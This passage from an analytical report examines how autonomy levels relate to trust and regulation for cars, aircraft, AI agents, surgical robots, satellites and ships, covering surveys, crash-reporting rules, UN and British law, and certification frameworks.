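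*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) compared how the robot, the person and the surroundings influence trust, using 10 correlational studies and 11 experiments. The robot's own characteristics, especially its performance, had the strongest association with trust. The surroundings had a moderate association, and there was little evidence that the person's characteristics mattered. The overall correlation between these factors and trust was a modest 0.26. In the experiments, changing the factors shifted trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

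This is encouraging for calibration, because people ought to trust a robot that performs well. But Hancock and colleagues counted the level of automation as one aspect of performance, along with reliability, predictability and false alarms. Their overall result therefore cannot separate the effect of giving a robot more authority from the effect of making it work better. It also fits poorly with Tanevska and colleagues' finding that trust was stable within each person, although their participants saw only a handful of pictures, which gave them little evidence of how the car performed.

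British defence researchers took a more practical approach with a scheme for fast-jet cockpits called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks, or PACT. It has six settings:

1. The pilot does the task alone.
2. The computer gives advice when the pilot asks for it.
3. The computer offers advice unprompted.
4. The computer gives advice and acts if the pilot authorises it.
5. The computer acts unless the pilot revokes the action.
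6. The computer acts automatically.

PACT resembles a short version of the ten-step scale, but it applies to each task separately, and the pilot authorises what the computer may do. For instance, a pilot could let the computer manage fuel automatically while keeping weapons release under direct command. PACT therefore avoids the Defense Science Board's objection to giving a whole aircraft one level.

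Researchers could also use the settings to measure reliance. A pilot who moves fuel management from approval to automatic has shown that they are willing to depend on the computer for that task, which is more informative than a trust rating out of seven. Researchers would still have to check how well the computer does each task to judge whether that willingness is justified.

### Cars that need no driver

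Public surveys can compare a much wider range of authority than most experiments. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) draws on surveys of about 2,000 Americans a year. Respondents first watched a video explaining the levels, and the analysis includes only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it. These drivers trusted Level 2 most to avoid a crash. Their trust in it rose over the period, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

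The survey's definitions of the levels stayed the same for all seven years, so changes in authority cannot explain why trust rose at one level and fell at others. Familiarity and news are better explanations, even though the answers seem to suggest that people trust a car less as it gains authority. Many new cars have Level 2 features, but most people know driverless cars only from reports, some of them about robotaxis passing stopped school buses or driving through police scenes. Drivers also remain in control at Level 2, so some of their trust in it may be trust in themselves.

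People's comfort also depended on the type of vehicle. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers became more comfortable with the idea of a Level 5 train or subway and less comfortable with Level 5 buses, robotaxis and private cars. The survey described the level of automation the same way for each, so people were considering more than the level. A train on its own track encounters fewer surprises than a taxi in city traffic, so it is reasonable to trust the train more.

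The survey also followed 316 drivers who answered both early and late in the period. More than half of those who first preferred Level 4 or 5 later chose a lower level, and about half of those who first preferred Level 0 or 1 moved up. Many ended at Level 2 or 3. Some of this apparent growth in agreement would occur even if nobody's opinion had changed, because a person who first chose Level 5 and then answered inconsistently could only move down.

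Polls find little trust in robotaxis, which operate at Level 4 and already carry passengers in several American cities. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports a 2025 survey by AAA, the American federation of motoring clubs, in which 13 percent of drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 percent a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to. It also reports that 74 percent knew about robotaxis and 53 percent would not choose to ride in one. The polling company YouGov asked 1,002 American adults about driverless taxis in August 2025, and 74 percent had little or no trust in them. Even if cost and convenience were the same, 78 percent would choose a human driver.

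Opinion may have softened since then. In *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, Broderick (2026) reported in October that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, though many were not ready to give up driving completely. Attitudes also vary between countries. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars.

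Few of these people have ridden in a driverless car. According to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 93 percent of American adults had never done so as of February. Most answers therefore reflect trust in the idea of driverless cars. They cannot show whether the public trusts robotaxis too little, because that depends on how safely a particular company's cars drive in a particular city, which the polls did not cover.

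Weather also affected the answers in the YouGov poll, where 29 percent would be comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather and 11 percent in any conditions. Rain would therefore lower many people's trust without changing the car's level. Their caution has some basis, since a Level 4 car's operational design domain may exclude bad weather. A well-designed car would refuse to set off in such weather, but passengers who do not know its limits cannot count on that.

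UT Austin found that three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control of an automated vehicle if something goes wrong. Level 4 vehicles do not require a passenger to take over, and Khastgir and colleagues' participants often intervened too late to prevent an accident. A steering wheel or stop button might therefore make passengers trust a robotaxi more without making it safer. Passengers who used these controls badly could make the car more dangerous.

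### Neither a steady change nor a peak

The evidence does not support a steady relationship between authority and trust. People usually gave low ratings to machines that acted without asking, as in the medication study and the American surveys. But users of the AI agent trusted it about as much when it was fully autonomous as when they approved every message, and some older adults preferred the fully automatic medication system. People's views of Levels 2, 4 and 5 also changed over seven years while the definitions stayed the same.

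These experiments do not establish that trust peaks at a middle level of authority. The highest trust scores went to the agent that asked only about sensitive messages and the medication system with an undo button, but these designs do not share a middle amount of authority in any useful sense. The agent stops before risky actions, while the medication system acts first and lets the user reverse the result. In the Japanese simulator, the two designs with the least authority were the most trusted. Three or four designs per experiment are also too few to establish a curve, especially when the designs differ in kind.

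A control condition could test whether the amount of authority matters. One agent would ask the user to approve the tenth of its messages that seem most sensitive, and another would ask about a random tenth. Both would act alone equally often, so a scale based on how often the user approves would put them at the same level. If people trusted the first agent more, it would have to be because of when it chose to ask. None of the experiments described here included this comparison, but the results on privacy leaks suggest that the choice would matter.

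Trust seems to depend on the task and on whether the person can prevent or correct a mistake that matters to them. A veto helps little if six seconds is too short to check the road, and an undo button can correct a wrong entry in a medication record but can't reverse a collision. This would explain why people may welcome the same kind of permission in one setting and dislike it in another. But this is an interpretation, because the experiments used different machines, people and questionnaires. You and Zhou varied both the authority and the task, but they collected trust ratings for each version of their system, not for each task.

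The distinctions between levels matter to people, and drivers behaved differently when they had to approve an action than when they could veto it. But a single scale ranks the levels in an order that does not match how much people trust them, and it omits details that people care about. Someone deciding whether to rely on a machine would learn more from a short description of each function, stating when it needs their consent, how long they have to object and whether they can reverse the result. PACT already separates the tasks, but a setting such as "acts unless the pilot revokes the action" does not specify how many seconds the pilot has to revoke it.

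Designers should also be careful about using trust scores to choose how much authority a machine should have. The researchers did not compare good and bad machines at each setting, so they could not show whether higher trust was better calibrated. Some drivers in Tsukuba were happy to approve an overtake without checking the mirror. A more reassuring approval button might raise their trust further, but it would not make them check the mirror.

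## Can road regulators rely on a declared level?

An official who allows a car onto public roads also depends on it, usually without having ridden in it. Often the first thing the official learns about the car is its level, which the manufacturer supplies. Relying on the manufacturer's level is harmless while it only describes the car, but it matters a great deal once legal duties depend on that level.

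### The maker's intention decides the level

SAE International assigns levels by the roles a design expects the person and the system to play, not by what they actually do. The 2018 edition of J3016 gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. This person still has the role of driver while neglecting it.

A road test alone therefore cannot settle a car's level. Suppose an inspector rides 500 miles in a car that never needs help. The car could be Level 4, or it could be an excellent Level 2 car whose maker knows of ten situations it cannot handle and counts on the driver to spot them. The inspector would see no difference until one of those situations came up. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* reflects this limit, since its method of classifying a feature requires the manufacturer's description of how to use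 it properly. An inspection can still expose some false claims, such as a Level 4 declaration for a car that has no means of stopping itself when a sensor fails.

The rule suits a vocabulary because engineers need to name a level before there is a car to test. The name would also be useless if it changed whenever a driver dozed off or a camera missed a cyclist.

Lawmakers have a different problem, because the company that declares a vehicle's level also bears the duties triggered by that declaration. Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* describes an earlier US federal policy, from September 2016, that explicitly required manufacturers to determine the level of their own test and production vehicles. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, would review the choice and advise the company if it disagreed.

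### The Level 2 loophole

In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust*, Widen and Koopman (2022) argue that the industry's efforts to win trust have caused concern instead. In their view, companies seek public trust partly so that they can manage testing and deployment without regulators interfering. According to a summary of the article, they judged the industry's conduct against an engineering standard for handling ethical concerns in design and two sets of recommendations on trustworthy AI. They conclude that the public should not accept appeals for trust from companies that resist their own profession's safety standards.

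*Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), a post on Koopman's blog, accuses companies of gaming the rules by promoting J3016 as a basis for safety regulation, although it is explicitly not a safety standard, and by using the "Level 2 loophole". In this loophole, a company puts an experimental self-driving car on public roads with a person supervising it, declares the car Level 2 because of that person, and so avoids the rules for automated driving.

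SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), known as J3018, covers prototypes at Levels 3 to 5 that have a test driver on board to take over. A Level 4 prototype therefore remains Level 4 with a test driver behind the wheel. But a company can declare a lower level by stating that the finished product will always need supervision. An outsider could contradict that only with evidence of the company's plans, which may be private or undecided.

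J3018 covers only Levels 3 to 5, so a company that declares its test car Level 2 also avoids the standard's guidance on training the person who is supposed to catch the car's mistakes.

### One fleet, two declarations

Much can depend on the declared level in American crash reporting. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes. It divides vehicles into those with Level 2 systems and those with an "automated driving system" (Level 3, 4 or 5).

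A company might build 50 cars and run them in an American city. The software steers, brakes and responds to traffic, while an employee in the driver's seat watches and intervenes when necessary. The company could declare that the finished car will always need a supervising driver, which makes it Level 2. Or it could declare that the finished car won't need one in this city, which makes today's car a Level 4 prototype. The car, the software and the employee are the same in both cases.

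| Duty | Declared Level 2 | Declared Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Yes | Yes |
| Report within five days if a vehicle needs towing but none of the above happens | No | Yes |
| Report monthly if the crash only damages property, at a likely cost of more than $1,000 | No | Yes |
| Report monthly if the damage is smaller, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No | Yes |
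| Report as a fleet operator, if another company built the cars | No | Yes |
| Follow SAE's guidance on test drivers, if the company or a regulator adopts it | No | Yes |
| Get a testing permit, in a state that requires one only from Level 3 upwards | No | Yes |

Suppose the fleet has 100 crashes in a year. Eight are serious enough for the first row, 12 more involve a tow-away, and 45 others cause more than $1,000 of damage. In 20 minor crashes the company's car hits something, and in the last 15 another vehicle bumps into it and does little harm. The company files 8 reports if it has declared Level 2 and 85 if it has declared Level 4. These numbers are invented, but any fleet with more minor crashes than serious ones would show a large gap. Anyone who compared the two totals might trust the Level 2 fleet far more, although the cars drove the same way.

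NHTSA's order has narrowed the loophole by counting a prototype as an automated driving system if the company intends the mature version to be one, whether or not a safety operator is on board. A company that plans a driverless product therefore cannot lawfully report its crashes under the Level 2 rules, and a false or missing report can cost up to $27,874 per day. But the classification still depends on what the company intends, which an investigator could infer partly from public statements. For example, Tesla's argument in California that "capability" referred to future software is some evidence about what it was planning to build.

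### The industry's reply, and a rule for test cars

Koopman's *Debunking AV Industry Positions on Standards and Regulations* reduces the industry's position to three messages: companies know best, rules stifle innovation, and computers will drive better than people. Koopman opposes that position, so the paraphrase probably leaves out its best arguments.

Carmakers' objections to the reporting order are more practical. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, commented on it in May. According to NHTSA's summary, the group wanted the five-day deadline to count business days instead of calendar days, and it questioned some of the definitions and NHTSA's estimate of how much work the reports involve. If a company spends two hours reporting each minor crash and nobody uses the information, its complaint is reasonable.

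A better reply to Widen and Koopman would be that a supervised car differs from an unsupervised one because someone in it can brake and is responsible for the driving. NHTSA can also investigate defects at any level. Heavier rules for supervised prototypes might encourage companies to remove the driver early, since they would face those rules either way.

This reply works well for a paid, trained employee on a short shift, but less well for a customer trying out unfinished software on the way home from work. Koopman's blog post includes a video of a driver testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta as the car turns unsafely into oncoming traffic. One clip can't show how often this happens, but the evidence on supervision in earlier sections makes it unwise to assume a human supervisor will always intervene in time.

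Widen and Koopman want lawmakers to ask whether a car is a finished product or a test platform, instead of relying on J3016. Ordinary rules would cover production cars with automation that resembles cruise control. Test platforms would have to follow J3018 whatever level their makers claim, so declaring Level 2 would no longer exempt a company from training its test drivers. They suggest that regulators and companies could work out the details through negotiated rulemaking.

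Under the proposal, regulators would look at what a company is doing now instead of what it intends, which is harder to check. An official can find out whether the company calls its software a beta, whether it collects failures to improve the next version, and whether it screens the drivers. These signs still don't clearly separate testing from a finished product, because carmakers now send software updates to finished cars too, and a company could stop using the word "beta" without changing anything else. J3018 covers only test drivers inside the vehicle, so regulators would need another standard for cars supervised from a control room.

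In JURIST's *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology*, Widen and Koopman returned to the subject in September 2023, after robotaxis in San Francisco had got stuck in wet cement and collided with a fire engine. They compared the industry to the American railways, which opposed air brakes and automatic couplers, lost the public's goodwill and then faced heavy regulation. They asked Congress and federal regulators to make the industry's safety standards compulsory, create a legal duty of care towards other road users with the manufacturer responsible, make crash data more transparent, and allow some local control over robotaxis. We can't predict from the railway comparison how the public will react this time. But their central point is that trust should depend on conduct, which fits the idea of warranted trust better than relying on a declared level does.

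### What American crash reports can show

The current version of the reporting order took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now and asked the White House budget office to renew approval to collect the reports. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The order uses the levels defined in the April 2021 edition of J3016, so a later edition doesn't change anyone's duties until NHTSA changes the order.

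NHTSA treats the levels differently because it thinks vehicles with automated driving systems, which have more authority over the driving, need closer oversight. The difference was smaller under the original rules, which also required reports of tow-away crashes at Level 2 (NHTSA, 2021). The 2025 version dropped that requirement for Level 2.

Some features of the order make it hard to evade. It covers any crash in which the system was on, or the driver had tried to switch it on, during the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report a crash if its car handed back control at the last moment. NHTSA chose 30 seconds partly to allow for drivers being confused about which mode was active, as some of the drivers in Gothenburg were. The duty to report begins when a crash is alleged, so a company can't wait until it has finished its own investigation.

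NHTSA rejected a request to exempt Level 2 systems from crash reporting altogether, because their reports had informed many of its investigations. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* also argued that oversight still depends on mandatory reports. But NHTSA declined to require independent verification, which it thought would delay the reports and make them more expensive. Instead, it looks for missing or inaccurate reports by checking police records, news stories and owners' complaints.

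The reports are a poor basis for deciding which level is safer. NHTSA expects about 3,700 first reports a year for Level 2 and 5,400 for automated driving systems, even though Level 2 features are much more common. Almost half of the reports for automated driving systems concern less serious crashes that a Level 2 company would not have to report. Companies do not have to state how many miles their fleets drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA acknowledges that it did not design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It uses the reports as an early warning of defects, and asks for the mileage or the exact SAE level if it investigates.

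A driver or city official therefore needs more than these totals to judge whether a Level 4 fleet deserves trust. They could compare the most serious crashes, which companies report in the same way at every level, dividing each count by mileage from another source. The comparison could still mislead, because the two kinds of car may drive on different roads.

### UN rules and the safety case

Many countries, including those of the European Union, base their vehicle rules on regulations that a United Nations forum adopts. Under these rules, a manufacturer must get an authority's approval before selling a type of vehicle. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that leaves the driver responsible, and Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, where the system drives within set limits. Council of the EU papers listed both among the regulations that the forum might amend in June 2026.

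On June 24, 2026, the forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that makers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They need a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and a safety management system, which is the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks. Feng and colleagues adapted safety cases for AI agents. The new regulation, number 185 in the text published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. A companion text serves countries such as the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

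UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules aim to strengthen trust among governments, companies and the public. The rules are more likely than a declared level to justify that trust, because they require an authority to examine evidence about the system. The maker's declaration still affects which requirements the car must meet, since a company that presents its car as driver assistance will apply under Regulation 171 and need not make the case for driverless operation. An authority must still inspect and approve the car.

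The strength of a safety case depends on who reviews it. A company writes the argument and selects much of the evidence, so an authority with few specialists may struggle to find what is missing. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but regarded them as the beginning of a framework that will need refining, not as final proof that the technology works.

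After adoption, the Secretary-General notifies the participating countries, and the regulation takes effect on its stated date only in those that have neither objected nor chosen to wait (United Nations, 2026). As of December 2026, the regulation is too new to have a record of approvals or crashes.

### Britain's self-driving test

Britain has moved furthest from relying on a declaration. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) sets a legal test that does not mention SAE levels. A vehicle passes if it meets two conditions:

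- its maker designed or adapted it with the intention that a feature would let it travel autonomously;
- it is capable of doing so safely and legally.

"Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of a traffic offence. The first condition resembles SAE's design-intent rule, but the second concerns how well the car drives. The Secretary of State, the minister responsible, decides whether the car passes.

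Parliament also tied the decision to particular places and circumstances. A car might pass on motorways in dry weather and fail in a city centre, and the authorisation must record where it passed. It must also state how a person switches the feature on and off and whether the car needs a "user-in-charge", someone in the vehicle who can take over. The Act generally protects that person from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If the car can ask the user to take over, the rules must ensure that any lawful user, including one with a disability, can notice the request and has enough time to respond. The car must also handle the situation safely if nobody responds. These details are much closer to what Level 3 drivers need to know than a level number is.

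Every authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for keeping it up to the standard. The minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle no longer passes the test or commits even a single traffic offence. A vehicle keeps its SAE level however badly it drives, so the fact that it is still authorised is a better reason to trust it than its level.

In Britain, the company with the 50-car fleet would gain little by carefully choosing which level to declare. Whatever level it chose, the cars would not be travelling autonomously under the Act while an employee watched the road, ready to intervene. To remove the employee, the company would have to prove what the cars can do. The incentive is the reverse of the American one, because a stronger claim can bring permission to operate without a driver. But Parliament left a gap for test cars, since a supervised prototype can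 stay outside the authorisation scheme, and it still needs a competent supervisor.

Much of the system is not yet working. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the government opened a consultation on a draft in June. In September, ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft, which covers matters such as obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. The statement still appears to be a draft as of December 2026. A wiki entry on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives late 2027 as the government's target for the full system.

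One part started on May 15, 2026, when officials became able to grant permits for automated services that resemble taxis or buses, with the consent of the local authorities concerned. Those authorities would learn little of what they want to know from a level. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) groups its criteria for giving consent under headings that include road danger, congestion, accessibility, passengers' safety and dealing with emergency services, and two robotaxis at Level 4 could differ on all of them.

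### Words reserved for authorised cars

From January 7, 2027, businesses may not use eight terms to promote a vehicle to its users in Britain unless the vehicle is officially self-driving. As of December 2026, this ban is law but not yet in force. The UK government's *The Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026) lists the terms as "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". Morgan Lewis' *New restrictions on advertising self driving vehicles in the UK* (2026) notes that the offence of using restricted terms had no effect until ministers specified some.

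A carmaker may still describe a single function as "autonomous emergency braking", as long as the description does not suggest that the whole car drives itself. The rule also covers close imitations of the banned terms. Even "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the name Tesla adopted in the United States, would probably break the rule for a car without authorisation, because it contains one of the eight terms.

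A company could avoid all eight and still mislead people with a picture of a sleeping driver. The UK Parliament therefore created a second offence, which covers any business communication likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Courts must assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot, so a company cannot defend itself by proving that its car can. It can argue that it took all reasonable precautions. Either offence carries up to two years in prison, and company officers can be personally liable.

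If the law works, a British buyer who sees the word "self-driving" will therefore know that an official has assessed the car, which they could not learn from "Level 4". The first cars to use the word may need less than that assessment, however. The UK government explained in its consultation that, until the authorisation system opens, the marketing rules also accept vehicles it has listed as self-driving under a 2018 law. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026), the government had not published any such list by February.

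### Which declarations deserve belief

These systems all distinguish a car that somebody must supervise from one that drives itself, and they differ in what happens next.

| System | Who decides the category | Evidence of safety before use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reporting | The company, by its intended product; NHTSA can investigate | None; the company reports crashes afterwards | In force |
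| UN Regulation 185 | The company applies, and an authority approves | A safety case and a safety management system | Adopted; takes effect country by country |
| British authorisation | The minister, using the self-driving test | Ability to drive safely and legally in stated places | Waiting for the safety principles |

Regulators can use a declared level to decide whom to question about a crash and which rules to apply. Even Britain, which avoids the SAE numbers, needs a line between supervised and unsupervised driving. But a level does not measure how well the car drives, so regulators should not treat it as evidence of safety.

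Regulators can trust some declarations more than others. A company that declares Level 4 in the United States must file extra reports, so it has little reason to claim that level falsely to NHTSA. Declaring Level 2 reduces a company's duties, so the regulator should ask for design documents and plans before accepting that declaration. In advertisements, companies have a reason to overstate the level, because a higher one may sell more cars. A regulator could compare what a company tells officials with what it tells customers and investors, and treat a mismatch as grounds for an inquiry.

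Regulators cannot tell from even an honest declaration of Level 4 how well a car performs, and American officials have begun to address this gap. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. A planned rule listed by the Office of Management and Budget would ask the public how to assess them. NHTSA expects to eventually choose driving skills that it can test objectively and repeatably, along with measures for predicting and tracking safety. It has not yet decided which skills to test or what score would be good enough.

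## Do levels help assurance outside road transport?

American carmakers largely declare their vehicles' levels themselves, but in aviation, shipping and medicine an authority usually examines a machine before it enters service. This examination is part of assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

In assurance, a level of autonomy can set how much evidence the maker has to produce, allocate responsibility between people and software, or only describe the product. A reviewer needs to know which use applies. If a high level triggers extra tests, passing them is a reason to trust the machine, but a level that only describes the machine is not.

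### Aviation classes that set the evidence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, uses levels to decide what an applicant has to prove. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA classifies an application by how it divides authority between a person and the system. The last column of the table gives invented examples, in which a pilot has to divert to another airport.

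| Class | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The system gathers or analyses information; the person decides | Shows the weather at each airport within range |
| 1B, assistance | The system supports a decision that the person makes | Recommends an airport |
| 2A, cooperation | The system decides and acts as the person directs, with a fixed division of tasks | Plans and flies the route to the airport the pilot chose |
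| 2B, collaboration | The system decides and acts under supervision, and the two can redistribute tasks as they go | Begins the diversion, then revises the plan with the pilot as a storm moves |
| 3A and 3B, advanced automation | The system decides and acts; a person steps in only after an alert (3A) or not at all (3B) | Diverts by itself |

The class determines which objectives the applicant must meet. Slides EASA presented in November 2025 mark objectives "L1+" or "L2+", according to the lowest level at which they apply. An application that moves from Level 1 to Level 2 therefore keeps its old objectives and gains new ones. At Level 1, the applicant must define where and how people will use the system, show that its training data are adequate, and assess its safety. EASA describes Level 2 as "human-AI teaming", in which systems make decisions automatically under human oversight. The applicant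 must also show that the person and the system can work together safely. In class 2B, for instance, they need a shared understanding of the situation.

EASA also considers how critical the function is. This is sensible, because a Level 1 system that miscalculates landing distance could cause a crash, while a Level 2 system that manages cabin lights probably could not.

The classes assume that people use the authority they have. A pilot who accepts every recommendation without checking it has in practice handed the decision to a Level 1 system. In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA recognises that operators may trust an AI system's outputs too much or too little, and insists that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a similar warning from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, that the label "AI" does not make a lower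 level of control or understanding acceptable.

As of December 2026, these requirements still appear to be a proposal rather than law. EASA published them as NPA 2025-07 on November 10, 2025, according to Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act that should also allow AI into other areas of aviation later. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

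### Risk tiers for AI agents

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026, also uses a level to help set the amount of scrutiny. It is a voluntary tool for organisations that build their own AI agents. A reviewer first picks one of Feng and colleagues' five levels, from operator to observer, then scores the agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions:

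- its autonomy, the scope of its decisions, and whether one action sets off others;
- its authority to act, the number of systems it can reach, and how far harm could spread;
- its memory, whether people can reverse its actions, and its control over other agents;
- the sensitivity of its data, the risk from combining data, and the routes by which data can leave.

The scores and the level together determine a tier, and each tier comes with recommended controls.

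| Tier | Rule | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| 2, medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5; Levels 3 and 4 can tip a borderline case | Limits on behaviour, an off switch, closer monitoring |
| 3, high | Any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at Level 5 | Validation by outsiders, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |

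One high score is enough to put a system in the top tier because the framework's designers did not want several low scores to hide a serious risk. Their example is a tool that helps professionals such as doctors make decisions. A person makes every final decision, so the tool is at Level 1 or 2, which on its own would suggest low risk. Its average score is also only 1.42. But some of these tools handle regulated data, which scores 3, so the tool is in Tier 3.

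The level has little influence on the result. The autonomy score already covers most of what the level measures, so an agent that acts without supervision would usually reach Tier 3 anyway. The average has no influence, because it can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, and that score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or 3.

The rules are also strict. They put four of the framework's seven typical agents in Tier 3 and the other three in Tier 2. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is in Tier 2, because it keeps a memory of the session and may read confidential code. An organisation with nearly all its agents in the upper tiers would learn little from the tiers about which to examine first.

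### Surgical robots and spacecraft

Some levels only describe the product. In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for surgical robots, inspired by those for cars.

| Level | Name | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or steadies a tool while the surgeon stays in control |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Performs a task, such as stitching, once the surgeon starts it |
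| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Works out ways to do a task; the surgeon chooses or approves one |
| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs the whole operation without a person |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a different test. Most surgical robots reach the market through a process called 510(k), according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *FDA Approved Surgical Robots* (last updated June 2025). The maker has to show that the robot is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. If the older device holds a needle and the new one also stitches, the maker has to show that the difference does not make the robot less safe or effective. The maker can do this without assigning a level of autonomy to either device.

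The comparison highlights what is new in each robot but could miss gradual change. If every model is slightly more independent than the last, a series of robots could pass from assistance to conditional autonomy without any single step looking large. Levels would help if crossing certain boundaries prompted the FDA to ask whether surgeons can still supervise the robot properly. As of December 2026, mainly researchers appear to use the levels, and they have assigned them to robots that the FDA had already cleared. Researchers have also proposed other ways to classify the robots, and *Robotic technology in surgery* notes that there is no universally accepted language for labelling them.

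Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, are unusually frank about the limits of a descriptive scale. Baker works for the defence company BlueHalo and Phillips for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They propose six levels for satellites, with ground controllers in the role that a driver has in a car:

- Level 0: the satellite can switch itself to a safe mode when something goes wrong, but controllers do all the analysis and decide everything else.
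- Level 1: it also keeps controllers informed about its condition and surroundings.
- Level 2: it forecasts risks and plans remedies, but waits for controllers to act on them.
- Level 3: it carries out the remedies itself, and submits plans for its mission to controllers for approval.
- Level 4: it plans and carries out missions, then reports what it did.
- Level 5: it sets the parameters of its own missions and reports on request.

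Baker and Phillips want the scale to help people explain satellites to lawmakers and the public, and they expect it to be useful in marketing. They concede that it offers "little help to designers or builders". The scale also leaves out the complexity of the satellite, its surroundings and its task, although all three affect how hard it is to make the satellite reliable.

Hobbs and colleagues (2023) separate maturity from autonomy. As Baker and Phillips quote them, autonomy levels usually define the roles of people and machines, "while readiness levels define the technical maturity of those systems". Engineers have long rated technologies on a nine-step readiness scale, where 9 is the most mature. Hobbs and colleagues adapted this idea for autonomous space systems, with one scale for the readiness of the autonomy, which covers four categories, and another for the readiness of trust.

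Suppose two satellites are both at Level 3, so each may repair its own faults. One has done so in orbit for five years and the other only in simulations, so the first is much more mature. The first satellite's controllers might still switch the function off because they cannot tell why it chooses a particular repair. They would then have autonomy that is ready to use but that they do not trust, as happened with NASA's early Mars rovers.

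Readiness is more relevant than autonomy level to a reviewer deciding whether to depend on the satellite. But people can come to trust a system that has only been lucky, so a high trust-readiness score should require evidence of how the satellite performs as well as how much its controllers trust it. The six autonomy levels and the readiness scales are researchers' proposals, and a rating on either does not give anyone permission to operate a satellite.

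### How shipping dropped its four degrees

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began with levels and then replaced them. In 2018 it set out to find which of its treaties would get in the way of ships with little or no crew. Baird Maritime's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee completes regulatory scoping exercise covering autonomous ships* lists the four degrees of autonomy it used:

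1. a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support;
2. a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board;
3. a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board;
4. a fully autonomous ship.

Even then, IMO said that the degrees were not a hierarchy and that a ship might operate at more than one during a voyage. In 2021 IMO still expected to write a code suitable for all four degrees. The finished code, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, uses "modes of operation" instead of degrees. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026, and IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) contains the full text.

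A mode of operation states whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether anyone is on board. Each certified ship carries a record that sets out, for every function and each part of the voyage, who or what performs the function, who supervises it, and where they are. Part of an invented ship's record might contain these entries:

| Part of voyage | Function | Performed by | Supervised by |
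|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Avoiding collisions | Software on board | Remote operator ashore |
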